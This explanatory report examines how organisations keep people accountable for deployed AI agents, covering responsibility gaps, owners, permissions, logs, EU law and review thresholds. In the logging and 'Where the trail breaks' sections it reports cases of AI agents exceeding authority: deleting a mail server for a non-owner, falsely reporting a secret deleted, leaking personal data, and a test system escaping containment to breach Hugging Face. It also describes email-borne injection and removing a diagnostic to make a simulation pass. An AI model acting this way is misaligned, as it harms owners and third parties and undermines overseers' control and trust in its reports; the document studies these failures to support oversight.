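# Keeping humans accountable for AI agents after deployment

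## What accountability means once an AI agent is in use

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out several steps towards a goal, without a person approving every step. Unlike a chatbot that only drafts a letter for its user to send, an agent can send the letter itself, book the meeting proposed in it and update the customer's file. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify an action and to bear consequences for it. Employers, professions and courts have long imposed this duty on people who act on behalf of others. AI agents make it harder to decide who has this duty, because an organisation can hand over a task in one sentence and the software then takes hundreds of actions that no person chose individually.

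A manufacturer might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads incoming invoices, compares them with orders, approves those that match and sends the money through the company's bank. The developer, here a software firm, is the organisation that built the model or the agent (the "provider" in European law). The deployer, here the manufacturer, is the organisation that puts the agent to work, gives it permissions and decides how people supervise it. A buyer in the company who asks the agent to settle an invoice is a user, and an accountant who checks its payments is a reviewer. The supplier is an affected third party, which never agreed to deal with an agent and may not know that the manufacturer uses one.

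### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier writes to the manufacturer with new bank details. The agent updates the supplier's record and sends €40,000 to the fraudster. This raises three separate questions: who must explain the payment, who deserves blame for it and who must cover the loss. In everyday speech, people use "responsible" for all three. In the narrower sense philosophers use, a person is responsible for a harm if it is fair to blame them for it, which normally requires some control over events and some knowledge of them. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to face a penalty.

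The head of accounts, whom the company named as answerable for the agent, set sensible limits and read its logs every week. She did nothing blameworthy and does not owe the debt, but she still has to explain the loss to the board and to the supplier. The company is liable whether or not it deserves blame. It still owes the supplier €40,000, because paying a stranger does not normally settle a debt. To save some paperwork, the technician gave the agent the right to edit bank details and told nobody, so he deserves blame. But if he has since left, nobody at the company can make him explain himself, and the supplier's claim is against the company.

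A person can also give an answer without accepting blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a justification, which denies any fault, from an excuse, which admits the fault but gives a reason not to blame the person for it. As a justification, the head of accounts might say that weekly checks were right for the sums at stake. As an excuse, she might concede that she should have reviewed the agent's editing rights, but add that she had no reasonable way of knowing about the technician's change. In either case, she owed an answer before anyone could decide whether to blame her.

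An AI agent cannot itself bear the consequences of its actions. Engineers can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off, but as DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, it has no career or professional standing to lose. An accountant tempted to skip a check knows that she may later be held responsible. The agent faces no such risk when it selects a payment, so the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben accepts that liability gives companies a reason to take care, but says that liability can affect the agent's actions only through the controls a company installs beforehand.

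### What changes at deployment

The developer tests its product before release, but much of what the payment agent can do is decided afterwards. The manufacturer decides how much the agent may spend and whether it may edit supplier records or only read them. It also writes the agent's standing instructions, and users add their own requests. The agent takes in more text as it works. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists the model's own output, tool results and messages from other agents among the things that steer it. In the payment case, the text the agent took in included a fraudster's email.

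Instructions can also conflict. If a manager tells the agent to clear all overdue invoices by Friday, that goal competes with an instruction to query anything odd. DeBardeleben describes the same conflict in scientific computing, where an agent told to rescue a failed physics simulation could get it to finish by removing the diagnostic that shows the physics is wrong.

The risk from connected tools depends on which ones are combined. Access to email is fairly harmless without access to the bank, and the fraud needed both. The developer may later replace the agent's underlying model, changing how the agent behaves under the same company limits and instructions. The agent's environment also changes as fraudsters learn which wording works.

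In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents in use, an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge or consent. A test of the model alone would miss this problem, because deleting a server is a legitimate request from the right person, and who that person is depends on the deployment. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that before deployment, people must decide and write down what harm is foreseeable, who has authority and who owes what to whom.

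### The responsibility gap

If the developer's tests do not settle these conditions and no person chooses each payment, it can seem that nobody is to blame when a payment goes wrong. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) named this idea and gave the best-known argument for it. The argument starts from the premise that people can fairly be blamed only if they know the relevant facts and can choose among alternative actions. This condition is easy to apply to ordinary machines. By describing in the manual how the machine will behave, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator, who is then responsible for normal use. The manufacturer remains responsible for defects. For example, someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

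Learning machines upset this division, according to Matthias, because their behaviour depends partly on what they encounter in operation. The programmer no longer writes the rules and cannot read them off a neural network. The programmer also has to permit errors, since a machine that learns by trial must sometimes try the wrong thing. The operator cannot take over the control that the programmer has lost, because some machines have better information than the people supervising them. Others, such as the controller of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building, handle too many variables too quickly for a person to follow. Matthias adds that society will not give these machines up, because simpler programs cannot do their work. He uses the term "responsibility gap" for the growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to deserve the blame. In one of his examples, a lift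 that has adapted to its building's traffic strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a business meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar conclusion about war by ruling out everyone who might be held responsible. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and the more it learns from experience, the weaker their connection with what it does. Sparrow compares them to the parents of grown children. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft out, as officers do when they fire long-range artillery. But artillery does not choose its targets, and if the aircraft really does, the officer would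 be blamed for a decision outside anyone's command. Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be held responsible either, because punishment requires a capacity to suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

The same process of elimination fits the payment agent quite well. The software firm warned in its documentation that the agent can misjudge, the head of accounts never saw the payment, and a fine cannot punish a program. But both arguments concern machines more independent than this one. Matthias's machines rewrite their own rules as they work, and Sparrow says that weapons which merely run without immediate human control raise no new ethical question. The model inside a typical company agent does not change between updates. Its instructions, stored notes and data account for most of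 what varies, and people decide much of what goes into them.

### The reply from human choices

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that there is a responsibility gap. They argue that some harms are accidents for which no one should be blamed, so no blame is missing. In other cases the blame is indirect. A drunk person may lack control over what they do and still be to blame, because they could have prevented it while sober. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, had already named designers, engineers, manufacturers and regulators as people who can be indirectly to blame.

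For an agent in use, the deployer belongs on that list. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace an agent's decision to delete a company's live systems back to permissions that a person defined, training that a person designed and a deployment that a person authorised. They think the word "autonomous" hides these human decisions. Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, whereas in moral philosophy since Kant it has meant the capacity to give oneself moral law. The payment agent is autonomous only in the engineers' sense. The technician could not have foreseen this particular fraud, but bogus changes of bank details are an old trick, and a phone call to the supplier would have exposed this one.

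An incident in July 2026 supports the reply on a larger scale. OpenAI was testing a system's hacking ability when the system escaped its test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. DeBardeleben notes that no person directed each action, but OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, weakened its tendency to refuse such work and relied on containment that failed.

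Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces an abundance of responsible people. He starts with a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but would wrong the parents by walking away as if the death had nothing to do with him. On Kiener's account, a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they fulfilled the duty. Kiener then imagines a self-driving car that crashes because an engineer's software misreads a gap in the fog and the owner has fitted tyres with poor grip. Both contributed to the crash, so each owes the victims a full answer, even though the other owes one too.

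Another objection is that responsibility does not always require control. *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson, 2014) reports that critics of Matthias and Sparrow point to strict liability, under which people are already liable, without proof of fault, for outcomes they could not control. This counts against Matthias, who treats moral and legal responsibility together, but it does not show that blaming people for those outcomes is fair.

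Both positions are incomplete. Matthias and Sparrow do not explain why control over the single action should be decisive when people chose the conditions under which the agent acted. The reply leaves open how far back to look, and what to do when every earlier choice was reasonable but the supplier's money is still gone. Baum and colleagues concede that their theory, which builds on Kiener's, determines who owes an explanation but leaves compensation open. They also set aside cases in which agents working for different people interact. The reply also works only if there is a person to hold responsible. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner's death. They suggest giving such agents limited legal personhood so that a court could seize their funds, much as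 maritime law lets a court arrest a ship whose owner is out of reach. The manufacturer's agent does not raise this problem, because it spends money from the company's account. In that case the reply seems the stronger position, provided that someone can prove who chose what.

### In, on and out of the loop

Those choices include where to place a person while the agent works. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens, so a payment leaves only after the accountant approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person steps in, so payments might wait in a queue for an hour and go out if the accountant does not stop them. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves or watches the action as it happens. The agent pays overnight and the accountant reads a report in the morning. One agent can work in all of these ways. The company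 may set an approval threshold so that the agent pays a €200 invoice alone but waits for a person to approve a €20,000 one.

The first two arrangements work less well with agents. If the accountant must approve every step, the company loses most of what it wanted from the agent. Matthias made the same point in 2004 about a machine for diagnosing lung cancer, which nobody would need if an expert could check every result. But someone who watches only the totals can miss a supplier that inflates each invoice by two per cent, because no single payment looks alarming. Baum and colleagues therefore want people to exercise control earlier as well, by writing down the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it must respect and the events that should bring in a person. Afterwards they inspect what the agent did and revise the document. On this view, the head of accounts can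 exercise control, and answer for it, without being involved when a payment is made.

Sparrow accepts that human approval of every lethal decision would avoid the gap for a time, but expects the speed of combat and the vulnerability of radio links to remove people from those decisions. Paying invoices involves much less of that pressure, because most suppliers can wait an hour for their money.

### Voluntary standards, supporting standards and binding rules

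How far anyone can insist on such arrangements depends on the kind of rule behind them. Voluntary standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, bind only those who adopt them. The manufacturer might follow the standard to reassure its customers, and a customer might write it into a contract, which would make ignoring it a breach. A court deciding whether the company took reasonable care may also consider what such standards recommend.

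Some standards support a law, and following them brings a legal advantage even though they remain voluntary. The European Union's AI Act uses harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a high-risk system conforms to one of these standards, its developer can presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption begins once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. A developer that doesn't follow the standard must demonstrate compliance another way.

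A binding rule applies whether or not anyone has agreed to it, and a regulator or court can enforce it. Article 14 of the AI Act obliges developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the Act separately obliges deployers to assign that oversight to competent people. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has pushed meaningful enforcement back to 2027–2028, according to Medsker and Virmani. Even then, these duties will not cover every agent that can lose a company money. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not paying a supplier's invoice. If the manufacturer's agent only pays invoices, the pressure to name an owner, keep logs and set approval limits has to come from voluntary standards, contracts and the general law on payments and company accounts.

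## Naming a responsible owner and tracing actions back to people

To hold people accountable for an agent's actions, an organisation has to be able to prove who made which decisions. Most of the evidence has to exist before anything goes wrong, because staff leave and an agent's own account of events can be false. The organisation has to decide who answers for the agent, write down what the agent may do, give it an identity that other systems can recognise, and record each action so that it can be traced to a person.

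### An owner who can stop the agent

The responsible owner is the named person in the deploying organisation who answers for what a given agent does. At the manufacturer this is the head of accounts. Naming her achieves little unless she can change the agent's limits and stop it herself. If only the IT department can cut off its access to the bank, she might notice a suspicious run of payments on Friday evening and have to wait until Monday to stop them. She also needs a deputy who can suspend the agent when she is away. When she changes jobs, her successor has to take over the agent in writing, or it will go on paying invoices with nobody responsible for it.

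Other people still answer for their own part. A technician is responsible for the connections he sets up, and a buyer is responsible for the tasks she gives the agent. The owner must be able to explain why the agent has its access, who checks its work and why it is still running.

Companies tend to think they have made someone responsible for an AI system when they haven't. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart does not prove that anyone oversees the system. Better evidence would be a record of who reviews it, what that person may decide, what should make them step in and whom they turn to next, as well as what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

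In large companies the difficulty starts earlier, because nobody knows how many agents there are. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten specialists in AI governance and surveyed 370 executives. In some companies, employees with no technical training had created thousands of agents with simple building tools. Nearly all the specialists wanted to start by listing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are still active. They also feared agents that keep giving themselves new tasks with no clear owner to switch them off. Elsayed and Jones both work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, so they have a commercial interest in this result. But the case for an inventory doesn't depend on their survey, because a company cannot name an owner for an agent it doesn't know about.

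### Writing down what the agent may do

A delegation record sets out the authority an organisation has given an agent. The manufacturer's record might let the payment agent pay invoices that match an order, up to €50,000 each and from one bank account. It might let the agent read supplier records but not edit them. It might also require the agent to accept tasks only from the purchasing team and to stop work on 31 March unless the head of accounts renews the permission. Baum and colleagues' oversight document would already cover the agent's purposes and limits, but a delegation record adds who granted each permission and when.

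A written limit doesn't stop an agent that has permission to exceed it. In the supplier fraud, the company could have had a rule against editing bank details and still lost the €40,000, because the technician had given the agent permission to edit them. To enforce such a rule, the company has to configure the supplier database to block the agent's edits. Someone also has to check the agent's actual permissions against the record periodically, or the two will stop matching.

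Under the security principle of least privilege, a person or program gets only the access its task requires. This is fairly easy to apply to an agent that pays invoices, but much harder for one told to "sort out the supplier's complaint", which might need the contract, the delivery records or six months of email. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply the principle when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. They also ask what happens when an agent combines data from several sources, because the person who receives the answer may have no right to see the combination. One workable approach is to start with narrow access and grant more for a single task, with an expiry time and a record of who approved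 it.

According to Elsayed and Jones, agents usually run with all the access of the employee who created them. A specialist in healthcare described how someone with access to patient records can build an agent and share it with a colleague who lacks that access, who can then get patient data just by asking the agent. A delegation record that bases an agent's access on its task, rather than on its creator's access, would prevent this if the hospital's systems enforced it.

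### Giving the agent its own identity

The bank and the company's own systems must be able to tell the agent apart from the people it works for. In NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe how often people fail to keep the two separate. Employees give an agent their own passwords, or run it on their computer under their own account. Developers give it an API key, a string of characters that lets anyone who has it use a service. These keys may stay valid for years, and developers often leave them unprotected in settings files and logs.

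Companies can avoid all of this with technology they already use for other software. For the payment agent, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The company registers the agent under its own identifier and links that identifier to the head of accounts.
2. When the agent starts up, it proves its identity with a cryptographic key. SPIFFE, an existing framework for identifying software, can issue such identities.
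3. A buyer signs in with her own login and asks the agent to settle an invoice. The company's authorisation server checks what the buyer may request and what the agent may do.
4. The server issues a token, a digital pass that allows this agent to make this payment on this buyer's behalf. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, defines how to issue and use such tokens.
5. The payment system checks the token, makes the payment and records both identities. The token expires a few minutes later.

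One extension to OAuth lets a token specify a detailed permission, such as a single payment up to a stated amount, where an older token might have given access to the whole payment system. Another ties the token to a secret key that the agent holds, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

None of this would have stopped the fraud by itself, because the company's real agent paid the fraudster using valid permissions. Identity and tokens show who acted and with what authority, but not whether the payment was sensible.

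### The log entry for one payment

The table below shows an invented log entry for the fraudulent payment. In this example, the agent may pay up to €50,000 without a person's approval.

| Field | Entry | What an investigator could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 10:42:08 | Whether the payment came before or after the change of bank details |
| Action and result | Transfer of €40,000 to the account ending 4471, with the bank's confirmation number | Whether the money really left, and where it went |
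| Agent | Payment agent 2, run 5816 | Whether an agent or an employee made the payment, and which one |
| Responsible owner | Head of accounts | Who had to answer for the agent on that date |
| Requester | Buyer, signed in with her own login | Whether the person who asked had the right to ask |
| Instruction | "Settle invoice 1107", plus version 14 of the standing instructions | Whether the agent followed its instructions or departed from them |
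| Data used | Invoice 1107, and the supplier record that the agent edited at 10:11 after an outside email | Where the fraudster's bank details came from |
| Permission | Delegation record 7 for the payment; for the edit, a right that the technician added on 2 September | Who gave the agent the power to do this |
| Approval | None, because the amount was below €50,000 | Whether any person reviewed the payment beforehand |
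| Model version | Model release, and the date of the last change to its settings | Whether an update had changed the agent's behaviour |

An investigator can see from this entry that the buyer made an ordinary request and the agent carried it out. The money went to the wrong place because of an edit half an hour earlier, which the investigator can trace to the fraudster's email and the technician. The investigator can also rule out other causes, such as a recent update by the developer if the model had not changed since the spring.

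The entry also makes it harder for the head of accounts to say she couldn't have known what the technician had done. She could have found the new permission there at any time in the two months before the fraud, whereas without a record of permissions she had no reasonable way of knowing about it. Better records therefore help identify who was to blame, and they can also give people knowledge they would otherwise lack, along with a duty to act on it.

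The agent must not be able to write or alter this log. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent that wiped its mail system to protect a secret reported that the secret was gone, but it had reset only its local setup, and its owner could still read the email on the mail provider's website. The agents in that study could also edit their own memory files and operating instructions. The payment agent's log should take the result from the bank and the permission from the authorisation server. The company can also include in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on.

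Some of the specialists whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed valued a trace of the agent's reasoning above an ordinary log, and one called such traces a gold mine for finding faults. Engineers may well find them useful, but the agent writes them itself, so an investigator should check them against the bank's records before relying on them.

### Where the trail breaks

When an agent uses a person's credentials, the log wrongly attributes the agent's actions to that person. If the payment agent ran under the head of accounts' login, the bank would record that she sent €40,000 to a fraudster, and she could not easily show that she hadn't. A buyer who had misused the login could also blame the agent, and the company could not easily disprove it. Security engineers call the missing property non-repudiation, which means that a person who authorised an action cannot later convincingly deny it. NIST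 says that the loss matters most in fields that depend on this property, such as financial transactions and the sharing of health information.

Calls between agents cause a different problem, because each system may record only its own step. Suppose the payment agent asks another company's agent to verify the supplier's bank details, and that agent asks a third. Every request might carry valid credentials, yet the manufacturer's log would contain only the answer "verified". The specialists in Elsayed and Jones's study feared that data could leak, or that one agent could persuade another to do something, several steps beyond what the user can see.

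Engineers are working on a partial remedy, a token that would carry the original request along the whole chain of calls and grant less authority at each step. For example, the payment agent might be able to spend €50,000 but would pass on only the right to check one supplier's account number. This works as long as every organisation in the chain supports such tokens and keeps its own logs. Booth and colleagues leave the hardest case, external agents from untrusted sources, out of their initial project.

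Agents sometimes act without a request from anyone. *Agents of Chaos* used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, files and other tools. By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every half hour to work through a checklist. If a checklist item prompts the agent to send an email, the log should make it possible to trace the email to whoever wrote the item. But the agent can edit the checklist too, so unless the software records who made each edit, the trail may end at an item the agent wrote.

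Agents may also take requests from people who have no right to make them. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents, four running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents received messages through their email accounts and the chat service Discord. They could run any command on their own virtual machines, which were separate from the researchers' personal computers. Each agent had an owner with administrative control, and the study calls anyone else who contacted it a non-owner.

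The agents did most of what non-owners asked, provided it did not look obviously harmful. One researcher told an agent named Ash that time was running out and asked for a table of recent emails. Ash gave him the senders and subject lines of 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine. When a non-owner asked another agent, Doug, for a meeting with its owner, Doug treated the request as suspicious and refused, but disclosed the owner's private email address.

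A third agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox where the researchers had planted made-up personal details. It refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email. When a non-owner asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it, including the Social Security number, a bank account and medical information.

A log without a requester field might have recorded nothing unusual here, because Jarvis read the mailbox and sent messages, and it was allowed to do both. The breach was in who asked it to. Recording only the requester's display name would help little, because anyone can choose one, and the study also found agents vulnerable to impersonation. The payment agent should therefore check a requester's login before it acts, and treat incoming emails as information, never as instructions.

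The study looked for weaknesses in early software. It showed that such failures happen but did not measure how often. Some attacks failed, including attempts to get agents to send forged emails and to tamper with data. Even so, one such failure is enough to show that a company cannot rely on an agent to work out for itself who has authority over it.

### What the law and the standards require

The EU AI Act is the only binding law among the main instruments that deal with owners and logs, and the relevant parts do not apply yet. Those parts cover high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act does not define "agent". They classify an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but not the payment agent.

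According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and does not require one named owner for each system, but a company would struggle to show that its overseers had authority without naming them.

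The amended text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system is working. Article 12 expressly requires people's names only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a crowd, which must log who verified each result. For other high-risk systems, a detailed log could meet the wording of Article 12 without recording who gave the instruction. Article 19 requires developers to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

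*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, changed the dates from which Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in certain products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as toys and lifts. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

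EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because the supporting standards were late. The European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management at AI system providers, in October 2026. The others, including the one on logging and human oversight, were still in development. For now, a company that wants to prepare has the text of the Act but very little official detail on what a good log contains.

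In the United States, NIST has started work on agents but has not issued any rules. In January and February 2026 it asked for information on securing agents, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative and published the paper by Booth and colleagues. The paper proposes a project at NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, to demonstrate how companies can identify agents, link them to the people they act for and log what the agents do. NIST also uses the paper to ask for advice on questions such as how to make logs tamper-proof and how to tie an agent's action to a person's authorisation. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

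By mid-November the centre had released a summary of the comments and was still deciding on the project's scope. Its page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the paper said "AI". The centre plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples, which will be voluntary for companies. But the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's voluntary frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what large customers demand of their suppliers.

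ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is also voluntary, but a company can pay an independent auditor to certify that it complies. The standard covers the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits that an organisation uses to manage AI. Senior management must assign responsibilities and make sure people know about them. An annex lists controls, which include defining roles for AI, dividing responsibilities between the organisation and its suppliers, and deciding when to keep event logs. The logs should at least cover the time a system is in use. A company may leave out a control if it justifies this in writing.

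A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore shows that a company has a process for assigning responsibility, but not that the payment agent has an owner who can stop it or that an investigator could trace a given payment. The standard doesn't specify what fields a log must contain, and certification doesn't bring the presumption of conformity that harmonised standards carry under the AI Act. A customer who wants more assurance could ask the manufacturer to trace one real payment from start to finish.

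### The owner as scapegoat

Naming a single owner also gives the company a scapegoat. The head of accounts did not choose the model. She may have asked for a second reviewer, and a finance director who wanted the savings may have refused. If the fraud becomes public, dismissing her is easier than admitting that the company gave her too little support. Reviewers can also be blamed for failures they could not prevent.

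An owner has to explain what the agent did, but her explanation may well be that somebody else made the decision that mattered. A good record helps her prove this because it contains the technician's change, the approval limit and the name of whoever set it. Giving the agent its own identity also protects her, because any payment it makes under her login looks like hers.

A committee that shared ownership would spread the blame, but each member might assume that another was watching the agent. It seems better to keep one owner for the agent as a whole and to record separately who made each important decision, including people senior to the owner. For example, the record should include the finance director's refusal to approve a second reviewer.

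These replies hold only if the owner has real power and the record is complete, and the company controls both. It can appoint a junior employee who has no say over the agent's budget, and a refusal given by phone may never be logged. An owner should at least be able to add her own entries to the record, keep access to it during a dispute, and suspend the agent without asking permission. If the company won't agree to that, she has good reason to turn down the role.

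### Logs and privacy

The log that protects the head of accounts also contains a lot of information about other people. It records when the buyer started work, what she asked for and how often she made mistakes, and a manager could use it to measure her performance. It may also hold emails from suppliers' employees, who never agreed to have them logged. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, advises that logs of AI decisions about individuals probably count as personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. That law already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk under the AI Act.

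Logs are also worth stealing because they can hold a lot of sensitive information in one place. Jarvis gave away a bank account number because it had access to old emails that contained one, and an intruder could find the same details in a log that copied every email. If the log also contains passwords or keys, the intruder could use them to get into the company's systems.

A company can meet much of this objection by recording less text. The entry for the fraudulent payment needs only a reference to invoice 1107. The log could store a digital fingerprint of the email that led to the change of bank details, so that an investigator can later confirm that a copy is genuine. The company can keep passwords and keys out of the log, limit who may read it and record each time someone does. It can also promise its staff in writing that it will use the log to investigate incidents and not to assess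 their work. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, but a company could do the same for any agent.

How long to keep the log is harder to decide. Privacy law favours deleting personal data once nobody needs it, but some frauds are discovered only at the annual audit, when a log kept for six months might already be gone. The company could keep the short fields, such as the requester, permission and result, for several years and delete the text of emails much sooner. But a deleted email cannot be recovered from its fingerprint, so if the fraud were discovered late, the investigator would know that an outside message had changed the bank details but could no longer read it. The company should therefore suspend deletion as soon as anyone disputes a payment.

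## Scaling human review to the consequences of an action

People can use a log to explain a bad payment after the money has gone. To prevent one, a person has to step in earlier, but no company has enough staff to check everything an agent does. A company therefore has to decide which actions need a person's approval, which a person should watch as they happen, which someone can check later, and which the agent must never take.

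### Sorting actions by consequence

Size matters because a wrong payment of €200,000 does more harm than one of €200, but reversibility often matters more. The manufacturer can correct a €5,000 error in its own ledger within a minute, but may never recover €5,000 paid to a fraudster. The number of people affected also matters. A wrong email to one supplier calls for an apology, while the same email to 5,000 customers could take weeks to put right. Speed determines whether a supervisor can intervene, since nobody watching a screen can stop a transfer that clears in ten seconds. The company may also be unsure how the agent will behave, perhaps because the task is new or the developer has just changed the model.

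The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has a similar list. It separates features that make an error more harmful, such as access to sensitive data, from features that make an error more likely, such as a complicated task. Access to outside systems counts as both, because an agent can leak data to them and attackers can use them to feed the agent instructions. IMDA also notes that an action may be hard to undo because it creates an obligation, as a contract or a sale does.

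It is safer for a company to classify an action by its most worrying feature than to add up scores for all its features, because in a total, the small size of a payment could cancel out the fact that nobody can get the money back. For the payment agent, this approach might produce the following classes.

| Action | What decides its class | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a €200 invoice that matches an order, to an account the company has used for years | Small loss, one supplier, long record of correct payments | Later sampling: the agent pays, and an accountant checks some of the payments each week |
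| Send the nightly batch of routine payments | Modest sums, but many suppliers at once | Live supervision: the batch waits an hour, and the accountant can stop it |
| Pay a supplier's new bank account for the first time | The company may never recover the money, and a fraudster may have supplied the details | Prior approval: the payment waits until a person agrees to it |
| Delete supplier records or raise the agent's own payment limit | Severe harm, and the agent does not need to do this | Prohibition: the agent has no technical permission |

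Dayos, a software company in Singapore, sorted its staff's IT requests in much the same way. According to IMDA, Dayos considered how bad a mistake would be for each type of request, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent now handles 60% of requests by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer checks a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between two systems, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

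It makes sense to ask whether review is realistic, because a check doesn't help if nobody has time to perform it. But Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible, and whether they are depends on who requested them. If an impostor obtains a reset, the company can change the password again, but it cannot undo what the impostor read in the meantime. So the class should depend on the worst plausible version of an action, including one that an attacker requests.

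### A threshold for approval

When actions differ mainly in how much money they put at risk, a company can calculate when prior approval is worth its cost. Let *p* be the share of payments that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong payments that a reviewer catches, *L* the loss from a wrong payment that the company cannot recover, and *c* the cost of one review. Without review, the average loss per payment is *p* × *L*. With review, the company still loses *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* on the errors the reviewer misses, and it also pays *c* for the check. Review therefore pays when

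*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

and the smallest loss worth a review is *c* ÷ (*p* × *d*).

Suppose an agent at a retailer gets 0.5% of its payments wrong, and a reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones. Each review costs $4, including overheads and the delay to the payment. If the retailer can recover nothing from a wrong payment, review saves more than it costs only for payments above $4 ÷ (0.005 × 0.7), or about $1,143.

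Reviewing all 2,000 payments would take about 67 hours a day, more than eight people's full-time work, and cost $8,000. If only 200 of them exceed $1,143, one person can review those in just under seven hours. That threshold changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Payments worth reviewing |
|---|---|
| As above | Over about $1,143 |
| The reviewer catches 30% of errors instead of 70% | Over about $2,667 |
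| The reviewer catches 70%, but the retailer recovers 80% of each loss | Over about $5,714 |
| The agent gets 5% of payments wrong instead of 0.5% | Over about $114 |

If the retailer can recover 80% of a wrong payment of $5,714, it would lose about $1,143, the same amount as before. Under the formula, the threshold rises when reviewers miss more errors, so fewer payments are reviewed even though the retailer is losing more money. A company in that position should try to improve the reviews or find another safeguard before it raises the threshold.

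Because *p* varies between kinds of payment, one agent may need several thresholds. The error rate of 5% might apply to payments into recently changed bank accounts, which would justify reviewing almost all of them. By the same formula, the manufacturer's limit of €50,000 was probably far too high. With a €4 review and a reviewer who catches 70% of errors, that limit would make sense only if the agent got about one payment in 8,750 wrong.

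The catch rate depends partly on which step the reviewer sees. An accountant reviewing the €40,000 payment would have seen a real invoice, a real order and the right supplier's name, and might well have approved it. The fraud was much easier to spot half an hour earlier, when the agent changed the bank details. Suppose a phone call to the supplier costs €20 and exposes 95% of such frauds. With €40,000 at stake, the call is worth making if more than about one change in 1,900 is fraudulent. If there are five changes a day and each call takes ten minutes, the calls take 50 minutes a day.

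The company needs time to measure these figures. Suppose the retailer's reviewer also checks 800 randomly chosen payments a month below the threshold. At an error rate of 0.5%, these would contain about four errors, and the reviewer would find about three. One month's results would give only a rough estimate of *p*. The catch rate is harder to measure, because nobody has a list of the errors the reviewer missed. It is better to start with a low threshold and raise it slowly as the evidence builds up.

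### Where the formula fails

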